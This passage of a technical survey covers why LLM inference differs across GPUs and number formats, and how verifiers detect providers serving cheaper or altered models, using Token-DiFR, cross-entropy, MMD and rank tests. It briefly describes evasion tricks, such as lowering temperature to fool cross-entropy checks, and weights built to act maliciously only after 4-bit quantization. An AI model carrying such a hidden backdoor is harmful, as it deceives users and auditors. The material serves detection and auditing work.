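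*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces one such difference from its origin to the generated text. The paper's system, ReproFuse, computes in FP32 and makes matrix multiplications bit-identical on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, but leaves attention to the standard kernels. In one maths problem, the H100's results first differed from those of the other two GPUs in the attention step of the first layer, by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The difference grew in later layers. At one position in the answer, the top token led the runner-up by 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ on the A100 and L40S, but the two tied exactly on the H100. The software breaks ties by choosing the token with the lower vocabulary number, so the H100 produced a different token. This was the only such change in 381,426 positions, and the final answer was the same on all three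 GPUs.

### Near-ties

In BF16, the noise is much larger and the logits are coarsely rounded. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 2⁴⁻⁷ = 0.125 apart. Suppose three kernels compute slightly different logits for tokens A and B. A logit between 20 and 20.125 rounds down if it is below the midpoint, 20.0625, and up if it is above.

| Kernel | A before rounding | B before rounding | A in BF16 | B in BF16 | Greedy choice |
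|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.05 | 20.08 | 20 | 20.125 | B |
| Second | 20.07 | 20.06 | 20.125 | 20 | A |
| Third | 20.05 | 20.06 | 20 | 20 | tie |

No logit moved by more than 0.02, yet the choice changed from B to A. Exact ties are also common. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found them at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. At the median rate, a 1,000-token answer contains about a dozen ties. Computing the last multiplication in FP32 removes most exact ties, but the noise from earlier layers remains.

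*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two BF16 runs of the same prompt that diverged at a position where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run is 1.133, which is e^0.125, so the two logits were probably one BF16 step apart in that run and equal in the second.

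How often rounding changes the top token depends on how close the top two tokens are. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, at 2.6 million positions in the answers of three models. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Even a margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up, and rounding will not reverse their order. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and changing the GPU type in ordinary BF16 inference shifted the margin by a median of 0.063.

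For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. This gives a rough estimate of how soon two honest runs will generate different tokens. With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, the shift exceeds the margin at 0.63% of positions. At half of these positions the shift is towards the runner-up, so the probability p of a flip is 0.00315 per token. The probability of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which is 61% for 300 tokens and 96% for 1,000.

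Cooper and colleagues made this estimate with the full distribution of shifts, and it exceeded the measured share of divergent answers by a median factor of 1.5. Part of the excess may arise because flips are not independent. Felicio found that disagreements between a model and a compressed or smaller model tend to cluster, and clustered flips affect fewer answers than the same number of scattered ones. In the BF16 measurements, the generated text differed between at least one pair of GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

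By the same estimate, a more precise format reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them, because the share of exposed positions is proportional to the noise. Ten times less noise means about ten times fewer flips, with no threshold below which they stop.

Near-ties also occur in random sampling. Even if the provider and verifier use the same seed, they can pick different tokens when the random draw lands close to the boundary between two tokens, because a small change in the probabilities can move the boundary past the draw.

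### The cascade

After a flip, the two runs no longer process the same input. One continues a sentence from "know" and the other from "have", and every later logit depends on that word. The two answers may reach the same conclusion, but their 200th tokens no longer correspond. Comparing the runs at that position would measure the difference between two texts, whatever hardware was used. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured the shift between GPUs only up to the first differing token.

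A replay avoids the problem by following the provider's tokens, a method called teacher forcing. If the provider wrote "know" and the verifier's own top token is "have", the verifier records a small disagreement and continues from "know", so both sides predict the next token from the same text. Earlier rounding differences still affect later positions through attention, but they can't lead to a different answer because the text is fixed.

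At the flip probability above, replaying a 1,000-token answer from an honest provider would produce about three disagreements. A freshly generated answer would diverge from the provider's after about 320 tokens on average.

Under teacher forcing, the number of disagreements also reflects how much the two computations' token probabilities differ. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities), with a median ratio of 1.05. This held for quantization, pruning (removing weights) and random noise added to the weights. It might also hold for differences between GPUs, although Felicio ran everything on H100s.

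### Twelve configurations, one set of prompts

Yuan and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how far honest runs drift apart when each generates its own text (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025 oral presentation). They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with vLLM and greedy sampling. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B), and two were ordinary chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The tasks came from the mathematics benchmarks AIME'24 and MATH500 and the easy, medium and hard parts of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

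Yuan and colleagues ran each model on every question in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were as follows.

| Benchmark | Format | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of answer length (tokens) | Questions with differing answers | Average position of first difference |
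|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 100% | 46 |
| AIME'24 | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 100% | 430 |
| AIME'24 | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| MATH500 | BF16 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% | 65 |
| MATH500 | FP16 | 1.12 | 2,090 | 86.0% | 395 |
| MATH500 | FP32 | 0.12 | 139 | 5.8% | 1,826 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | BF16 | 1.19 | 8,036 | 100% | 44 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | FP16 | 1.98 | 7,477 | 100% | 216 |
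| LiveCodeBench-Hard | FP32 | 0.42 | 646 | 24.4% | 5,808 |

The paper's headline figures, 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length, are the standard deviations in the first row, not the gaps between the best and worst configurations. The accuracy gap is larger, because twelve results with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17 points. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was only about one point.

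The output lengths of both reasoning models varied by thousands of tokens on every benchmark. The chat models' lengths had standard deviations of 8 to 211 tokens in BF16, but those models could write at most 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning models could write 32,768.

For the reasoning models in BF16, the 12 answers first disagreed after only 31 to 77 tokens on average, depending on the benchmark. A verifier who compares only two runs would usually see the first disagreement later, because these averages count a disagreement between any two of the 12 answers.

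FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, so its rounding errors are an eighth of the size. Measurements on MATH500 come close to this factor. The probability of the chosen token varied about seven times less in FP16, and the first difference came six times later. Still, 86% of the FP16 answers diverged, because they are thousands of tokens long and a single changed token is enough to make an answer diverge. Accuracy on MATH500 varied no less in FP16 than in BF16.

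FP32 has 16 more fraction bits than BF16, so it should nearly eliminate flips. It does for most questions, but 30% of the answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on LiveCodeBench-Hard still differed somewhere. (For the Qwen-based model on MATH500, the main text gives 2.2%, but the appendix gives 5.8%, the figure used in the table.) Cooper and colleagues tested the same Llama-based model on MATH500 with FP32 arithmetic and found that 0.4% of problems diverged, against 6% in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Cooper and colleagues compared three GPU types without varying the GPU count or batch size, which may account for part of the gap. The gap may also exist because some of the nominal FP32 operations ran in TF32, which Cooper and colleagues warn can happen unless the user disables TF32 in several places.

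The individual settings had less consistent effects. Token probabilities mostly varied less with larger batches, and they varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They usually varied more on four L40S cards than on two, but often varied less on four A100s than on two.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the accuracy over several runs per question. On MATH500, the average varied across configurations by 0.3 to 0.6 points in BF16. On AIME'24, with 64 runs per problem, the average varied more in FP32 than in BF16 for one model, so most of the variation there is probably ordinary sampling noise.

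### When the difference switches an expert

In the layers considered so far, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, and only the final choice of a token can change abruptly. In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts inside the network can also change abruptly. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router computes a score for every expert, keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns their scores into weights that sum to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of these experts' outputs.

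Suppose K is 2 and three experts have scores of 2.000, 1.501 and 1.500. The first gets a weight of 0.62 and the second 0.38. If rounding raises the third score by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second, at practically the same weight g. The output then changes by about g × (E₃(x) − E₂(x)), where E₂(x) and E₃(x) are the outputs of the two experts. The size of this change depends on how much the two outputs differ, regardless of the size of the rounding error. The change is limited because the lowest-ranked selected expert always has the smallest weight, which is even smaller in models that use more experts per token.

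Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning often meet this problem, because one program generates the answers and another in effect replays them to recompute their probabilities. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, used the inference program SGLang to generate Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 maths problems, then passed the same tokens through the training program Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two programs. For 94% of tokens, the choice differed in at least one layer.

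For the mixture-of-experts model, the KL divergence between the two programs, a measure of how far apart their probability distributions are, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a similar but dense model with no router. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model. When Ma and colleagues recorded the experts chosen during generation and forced Megatron to use them, the divergence fell to 0.00075 and these large discrepancies became about as rare as in the dense model. Switched experts therefore explain most of the extra disagreement. The 10% figure is probably too high for a verifier who uses the same program as the provider, because SGLang and Megatron differ more than two honestly run inference servers normally would.

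*MoE Pretraining* (2026) confirms that divergence starts with near-ties. When only the way a training run was divided among GPUs changed, the routing decisions that flipped in the first 16 steps were almost exactly those with the smallest margins. Later, clear decisions flipped too, because the weights had begun to differ. This later stage can't occur in inference, where the weights are fixed.

Changes in routing explain a smaller share of the changed tokens when the disturbance is large. When Felicio quantized two mixture-of-experts models to 4 bits, routing changes accounted for only 7% to 15%. Expert switching therefore accounts for a larger share of benign noise than of the effect of a cheaper model, which makes the verifier's job harder. The verifier could ask the provider to log its experts and use them in the replay, as Ma and colleagues did for training. It would then have to check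 that the router's scores were nearly tied wherever the logged experts differ from its own. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could pick experts freely.

### Separating the causes on one kind of server

In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (1 December 2026), Ronan tested Qwen3 models in vLLM on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. In a first experiment, Ronan sent the MMLU-Pro benchmark questions twice to the same running server, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model with greedy sampling. Only 32.0% of the answers matched byte for byte, although 91.7% received the same grade both times.

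For the main experiment, Ronan fixed the analysis in advance and used a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,244 questions and four GPU types. Ronan ran vLLM as an offline program with a fixed schedule to vary the causes one at a time. One cause was the compile cache, where vLLM stores kernels compiled during an earlier startup. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with ordinary web servers.

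| What changed between two runs | Graded answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Restart with a filled cache, same request order (GB300, RTX PRO 6000, GB10) | 0–0.013% |
| The same on an RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Request order | 3.7–4.6% |
| Compile cache emptied | up to 4.7% |
| GPU type | 3.8–5.0% |
| Fresh web server, 96 requests at a time | 4.7–6.1% |

The same web server reproduced every text when it handled one request at a time. Most of the noise in the first experiment therefore came from dynamic batching. This groups requests that arrive together, which changes the reduction order, as Thinking Machines had found. With vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, three of the GPU types gave byte-identical text, within and across devices. The GB300's output still depended on the state of its compile cache and matched none of the others.

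Every change except the restarts flipped a similar share of grades, probably because each one shifts the logits enough to tip a near-tie between tokens somewhere in most answers. Once the text has diverged, further token flips add little. Cankaya's comparisons on fixed tokens could rank the causes by size, but freely generated answers largely obscure those differences.

Another hidden part of the server's state is the prefix cache, which keeps the KV cache of a prompt's opening so that the next request with the same opening can reuse it. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns, sending one request at a time. Switching the prefix cache on changed the model's course of action in 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 75.0% with 4-bit weights. With the cache off, none of 800 repetitions differed. When Patodiya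 restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs also repeated exactly on all 40 items, but they differed from the uncached runs on 14 of them. A request does not record the state of the cache, so a verifier can reproduce a cached answer only if the provider logs that state.

### A date that looked like hardware noise

Cooper and colleagues found a source of false mismatches unrelated to arithmetic. Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others. Up to 37.6% of prompts then appeared to diverge between GPUs in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. The fault affected both the standard system and the corrected one. The researchers held the date constant in all the experiments they reported.

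A replay can go wrong in the same way if the verifier rebuilds the prompt from the customer's message a day later. Every position would then have a slightly different context, and the provider would appear to be deviating by a small but persistent amount. The provider should therefore hand over the complete prompt as a list of token numbers. The verifier can check separately that the list consists only of the customer's message and the agreed template.

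### What a verifier can compare

A verifier should not require a newly generated answer to match the provider's exactly, and checking only whether the two texts are similar is not much better. In BF16, answers to the same question can differ in length by thousands of tokens even when the provider ran the claimed model, and a difference in the last bit of a single value can change the text as much as switching GPUs.

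Average accuracy over many questions can in principle be compared between runs, but only coarsely. In Ronan's first experiment, the standard error between two identical runs was 0.4 points with 6,016 questions and 1.9 points with 250, so a provider who scores three points lower on 250 questions may have done nothing wrong. Accuracy can also fail to reveal real changes. Felicio pruned one model by two methods that changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered its score on a maths benchmark by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

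Scores for single tokens are comparable as long as both sides process identical tokens from the start of the prompt onwards. Even then, counting mismatches ignores the size of the score gap. If the provider's token scores 0.1 below the verifier's top-scoring token, BF16 rounding is enough to explain the mismatch. A gap of 5 is very hard to explain by rounding in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model, an honest run can occasionally produce a large gap when a token is routed to a different expert.

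## Scoring tokens against a replay with the same random seed

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), a score that measures the size of each disagreement between the provider and the replay. It also works for random sampling if both sides use the same random numbers.

### Sampling with shared noise

vLLM draws random tokens by a method known as Gumbel-Max sampling. For each token i in the vocabulary, the program generates a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It then picks the token with the largest total

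vᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. With noise of this form, token i wins with probability exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T), which is exactly its probability under ordinary random sampling. At T = 0 the noise drops out and the rule becomes greedy sampling.

The noise is the only source of randomness. If the provider and verifier use the same seed and random number generator, they add identical noise to their logits, so they can choose different tokens only if their logits differ. Honest runs then disagree only when the two highest sums of logit and noise are nearly tied, just as greedy runs disagree only when the two highest logits are nearly tied.

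During the replay, the verifier computes its own logits ℓ̂ᵢ, adds the shared noise and compares the provider's token c with the best total:

score(c) = maxᵢ(ℓ̂ᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ̂_c + T·g_c)

The score is 0 if the verifier would have picked the same token and positive otherwise. The provider has to share only its tokens, because the verifier computes every logit in the formula.

Here is one token with a three-word vocabulary, a temperature of 1 and invented numbers.

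| Token | Shared noise | Provider's logit | Provider's total | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | −0.30 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| blue | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| green | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The provider outputs "blue", while the verifier would have chosen "red". The score is 1.74 − 1.72 = 0.02, which a small rounding difference in the logits easily explains. Suppose instead that the provider secretly runs a 4-bit copy of the model, whose logits are 1.70, 1.30 and 1.15. The totals become 1.40, 1.55 and 1.75, so the provider outputs "green". The verifier's score for "green" is 1.74 − 0.81 = 0.93, far more than the noise in this example can explain. If the 4-bit copy had happened to choose "red", the score would have been 0, and this token would not have helped the verifier detect the substitution.

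Most tokens don't help detect a different model or seed. In the experiments described below, 4-bit models chose the same token as the replay at 92% to 93% of positions. Even a provider with the wrong seed matched the replay at 76% to 85% of positions, depending on the model, because one token is often so likely that the noise can't change the outcome.

### From token scores to a verdict

Many services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. A top-k filter keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. If a token narrowly passes the provider's filter but narrowly fails the verifier's, the verifier could never have drawn it, so the token gets an infinite score. This happened to between 0.01% and 0.24% of tokens in honest runs, and to about 1% of tokens from 4-bit models.

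A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so the verifier clips the scores. It sets a cap at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs and lowers any score above the cap to that value. Karvonen and colleagues found that the 99.9th percentile generally works well for detecting quantization and the 99.999th for rare bugs. With a low cap, the average depends mostly on how often the tokens differ, and raising the cap lets a few large deviations dominate. In some cases, choosing the cap well reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

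The verifier then averages the clipped scores over a batch and compares the average with the tolerance. To set the tolerance, Karvonen's team split the tokens of each configuration into two halves. They took the clipping levels from the honest scores in the first half and drew random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens, each from a single configuration. They trained a simple classifier on these batches to separate honest averages from those of a given violation, and tested it on the second half. They treated only higher scores as suspicious, to avoid penalising a provider whose setup matched the verifier's unusually well.

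Each batch was a random selection of tokens, so its tokens came from many different answers. A real audit may have only a few complete answers, and disagreements can cluster within an answer, as Felicio found for compressed models. Averages over such batches would vary more than in the experiment, so a real audit may need somewhat more tokens than reported here.

### Three models, honest runs and violations

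The experiment used two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts from the chat dataset UltraChat with up to 512 tokens per answer. Many answers were shorter, and the published score tables cover 380,000 to 810,000 tokens per configuration.

The reference configuration was vLLM on one H200 GPU with BF16 weights and activations, a temperature of 1, top-k of 50, top-p of 0.95 and a fixed seed. The verifier replayed every answer with this configuration. Four other configurations also counted as honest:

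- vLLM on four H200s with tensor parallelism
- vLLM on one A100
- vLLM on four A100s with tensor parallelism
- Hugging Face's Transformers library on one H200, with added code that reproduced vLLM's sampling

Each violation changed one thing. The provider used 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. A simulated sampling bug picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32, regardless of their logits. All the violations ran on a single H200, the same hardware as the verifier used.

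### Matched and mismatched hardware

For the two dense models, the provider's hardware made almost no difference. About 99% of tokens matched the replay in every honest configuration, including with Hugging Face's library. The verifier needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and roughly 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an FP8 KV cache. A few thousand tokens were enough for near-perfect detection of every violation.

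Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved like the dense models as long as the provider's GPU type, parallelism and inference program matched the verifier's. A few thousand tokens were then enough to detect even the change in temperature. Detection became harder when Karvonen and colleagues set a single tolerance using all the honest vLLM runs. The table shows the AUC for this pooled setting, counting only false positive rates below 1%.

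| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract gives an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens. That is the ordinary AUC, which covers all false positive rates. For this model, a verifier who accepts at most 1% false positives needs closer to 1,000 tokens.

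The temperature column does not improve with more tokens, and the scoring formula explains why. Suppose that provider and verifier have identical logits, but the provider samples at 1.1 and picks c, while the verifier would have picked b at a temperature of 1. Since c won for the provider,

ℓ_c + 1.1·g_c ≥ ℓ_b + 1.1·g_b

and rearranging this gives

score(c) = (ℓ_b + g_b) − (ℓ_c + g_c) ≤ 0.1·(g_c − g_b)

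The score can be at most a tenth of the difference between two noise values. Gumbel noise exceeds 5 less than 1% of the time, so scores above 0.5 are very rare. In the measurements, only about one finite score in 10,000 was above 0.51, but 1% of the tokens from an honest A100 scored above 0.61. The violation therefore produced smaller scores than some of the noise that the verifier had agreed to accept, and averaging over more tokens can't change that.

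The sampling bug that picks between the top two tokens also went undetected when scores were pooled. It affects only 1% of tokens and often picks the right one anyway, so it barely changes the average. Setting all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging made detection perfect at 10,000 tokens. A verifier can compute several such averages from the same replay with almost no extra computation.

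### An honest run that looks like a violation

The tolerance in the table above excludes one of the honest configurations, Hugging Face's library. The raw scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show why.

| Run | Tokens matching the replay | Mean score | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (reference) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
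| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| FP8 KV cache (violation) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights (violation) | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 |

The high percentiles of the Hugging Face run are about three to four times those of the FP8 KV cache, although Karvonen and colleagues describe the two as being of the same order. The run's mean is higher than even that of the 4-bit model. The team could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts architecture or details of the two programs caused the gap. Randomness is an unlikely cause, since Cankaya found that repeated vLLM runs of this model give bit-identical log-probabilities. The Hugging Face run also produced 806,271 tokens, compared with about 630,000 in each honest vLLM run. Rounding differences alone should leave the average answer length about the same, so the two setups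 may have differed in some other way.

The team decided that this much noise was too large to count as benign and separately reported the results that included the Hugging Face run. With that run included, an FP8 KV cache was hard to detect, but the verifier could still detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds from modest batches. The 4-bit weights probably remained detectable because of clipping. The 4-bit model disagreed with the replay more often than the Hugging Face run did, but by smaller amounts, and clipping the largest scores makes the frequency of disagreement matter more.

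With the Hugging Face run excluded, the 1% false positive rate applies only to providers who run vLLM on the GPUs in the pool. A provider who served the correct BF16 weights through Hugging Face's library would probably fail every check. The Hugging Face run met the specification for weights, number format and sampling, but the researchers excluded it because of its scores.

Different inference programs can make the same model behave differently, and a customer who objects to the effect of an FP8 KV cache has reason to object to an equally large effect from another cause. Karvonen's team let the user decide which differences are acceptable. A failed check then shows only that the provider's run differed from the reference by more than the accepted runs do. It is evidence of cheating only if the specification named the inference program beforehand.

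Judging by these percentiles, the limit was also applied unevenly. The single A100 stayed in the pool although it scored higher than the FP8 KV cache at both percentiles. This is probably one reason the pooled test needed up to 10,000 tokens to detect the FP8 KV cache reliably.

*EigenAI* (2026) measured logit differences of about 10⁻⁷ between A100s and H100s, and proposes a separate group of verifiers for each GPU architecture to avoid pooling different GPUs. Karvonen's team instead recommend, as simpler in practice, keeping one reference setup and deliberately disturbing it, for example with an FP8 KV cache. The verifier then accepts any run that deviates no more than the disturbed one. It doesn't have to list every honest configuration, but it can no longer detect the chosen disturbance.

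A 2026 follow-up, *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, shows that calibration must also account for the number format. It examines an attack in which weights are prepared to behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization to 4 bits. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments as well as malicious ones. When calibrated on an honest model at the same 4-bit precision, it flagged every malicious version and no clean ones. The experiments covered three small models and two 4-bit formats. A verifier who knows that the provider is allowed to serve 4-bit weights should therefore calibrate on 4-bit weights.

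### What the provider has to disclose

Sharing a seed is useful only if the verifier knows how the provider turns it into tokens. The verifier can easily learn this for vLLM, whose sampling code is public and only a few dozen lines long. Some other programs, including Hugging Face's library, use a different method. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as the token's probability, then draw a random number and pick the token whose interval contains it. For these programs, Karvonen and colleagues give a different score, based on the probability that a small error in the random number would move it into the interval of the provider's token.

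Replay is even more complicated with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The provider would have to record for each token whether the large model accepted it, replaced it or added it after accepting all the proposals. The verifier would then replay both models. The researchers described this procedure but did not test it.

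Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random noise, so anyone with the public weights can check a provider without its cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen's team tried this on five services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the team's own BF16 model and the same model with an FP8 KV cache. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of an FP8 model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A verifier can't tell a different prompt from a cheaper model by the score alone, so it has to inspect the prompts as well.

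The later version of the paper, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, puts more emphasis on such checks. It presents Token-DiFR as a method that anyone can use today on open-weight models at temperature 0, and adds that shared seeds would let a verifier check any logged request after the fact, at any temperature. Without checks on ordinary requests, a dishonest provider could recognise requests at temperature 0, answer them with the correct model and use a cheaper one for everyone else.

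### Cross-entropy

Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the provider's tokens are under the claimed model by using cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the replay gives each token. Tokens from a quantized model tend to be slightly less likely under the original model, which raises the average. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect violations such as quantization.

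A provider can also manipulate cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often. In the experiment, the mean cross-entropy of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.50 for the reference run and 0.56 with 4-bit weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 reduced the 4-bit model's mean to 0.46, so a verifier looking for high values would find nothing wrong. Detectors based on cross-entropy fell to near chance under this attack.

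Token-DiFR still distinguished the 4-bit model from honest runs after the temperature changed. The 4-bit model's mean score rose from 0.04 to 0.05, while honest runs of the same model averaged less than 0.005. With a fixed seed, nearly every token has only one correct value, whereas many different texts can have the right average likelihood.

Cross-entropy detects some changes better than Token-DiFR. The temperature of 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed in the pooled setting directly raises average cross-entropy, from 0.27 to 0.29 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.50 to 0.62 for Llama. Cross-entropy also detected the bug that chooses between the top two tokens. Both scores come from the same replay, so a verifier has little reason to use only one. For cross-entropy, however, the verifier has to compare similar texts, because a list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random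 ones even if the provider sampled both correctly.

### Tests that compare distributions

Other tests don't score the provider's text against a seed at all. They check whether many answers from the provider look like samples from the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts repeatedly to the provider and to a local copy of the model. They then compare the answers in pairs and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should agree with an answer from the other about as often as two answers from the same source agree. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

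MMD = (average agreement within the reference) + (average agreement within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the share of violations it catches) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It had much less power to distinguish FP16 from FP32, a difference most verifiers would want to ignore. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted a service if its answers were consistent with either FP32 or FP16 weights. They acknowledge that this may have reduced the test's power.

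Sending the same prompt many times can give an audit away. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore ask the provider for only one answer to each prompt and use ordinary user questions. The local model generates many answers to the same prompt. For every answer, the verifier looks up where each token stood in the local model's ranking of possible next tokens and averages the logarithms of these ranks. It then computes the provider's percentile among the local answers:

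r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) / m

where m is the number of local answers and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider runs the claimed model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of whether numbers follow a given distribution, checks this over all the prompts. With the same number of requests to the provider, it had more power than the MMD test in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried.

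This test replaces some of the requests with a lot of local computation. Karvonen and colleagues note that it uses 100 local answers per prompt, whereas Token-DiFR needs one forward pass per answer. They also note that the test did not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, while Token-DiFR does so within a few thousand tokens.

Unknown provider settings are a larger problem for a verifier than rounding. Honest providers use different temperatures, add system prompts or penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated several tests on 16 to 19 such configurations of the same model, then simulated providers who answer 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests and short answers, adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test caught none of these providers.

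Their own test first fits one temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most differences in settings. For each answer, it adds up how much more surprising the tokens were than the model predicts at that temperature, then divides the sum by its standard deviation. It then counts the answers that score above 3. On short answers, this caught 33% of the simulated providers who mixed in the previous release of Qwen and 89% of those who mixed in a smaller Gemma model. For each of 26 ordinary honest services, it flagged at most 6.9% of audits.

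The pool of honest configurations also contained versions with FP8 and 4-bit integer weights, so the test can't be expected to detect quantization. Services that ran 4-bit floating-point weights failed at most 1.3% of audits with short answers. *API-TAIL* can therefore help a customer who suspects that some answers come from a different model, but checking that a service runs the BF16 weights it charges for requires a closer test, such as Token-DiFR.

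## Comparing internal activations within a tolerance

A matching token adds nothing to a Token-DiFR score, and even a 4-bit model's tokens match the replay at more than 90% of positions. The activations still differ where the tokens match, so they provide evidence at every position. Karvonen and colleagues call tokens a discontinuous signal and activations a continuous one.

Most schemes compare the final hidden state, which is the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its logits. It depends on the computation in all the earlier layers, so a change in the weights or the KV cache normally changes it too. Once the text is fixed, it doesn't depend on the random seed, so the provider and verifier don't have to share one.

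The drawback is that the provider has to capture hidden states during generation and store or send them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes in BF16. Sending one per token would add 8 MB to a 1,000-token answer, so practical schemes send a fingerprint instead.

### TOPLOC

TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect published in 2025, keeps only the largest activations. The provider takes the final hidden states of 32 consecutive tokens (131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and selects the 128 largest. Small rounding differences rarely remove a large activation from this list.

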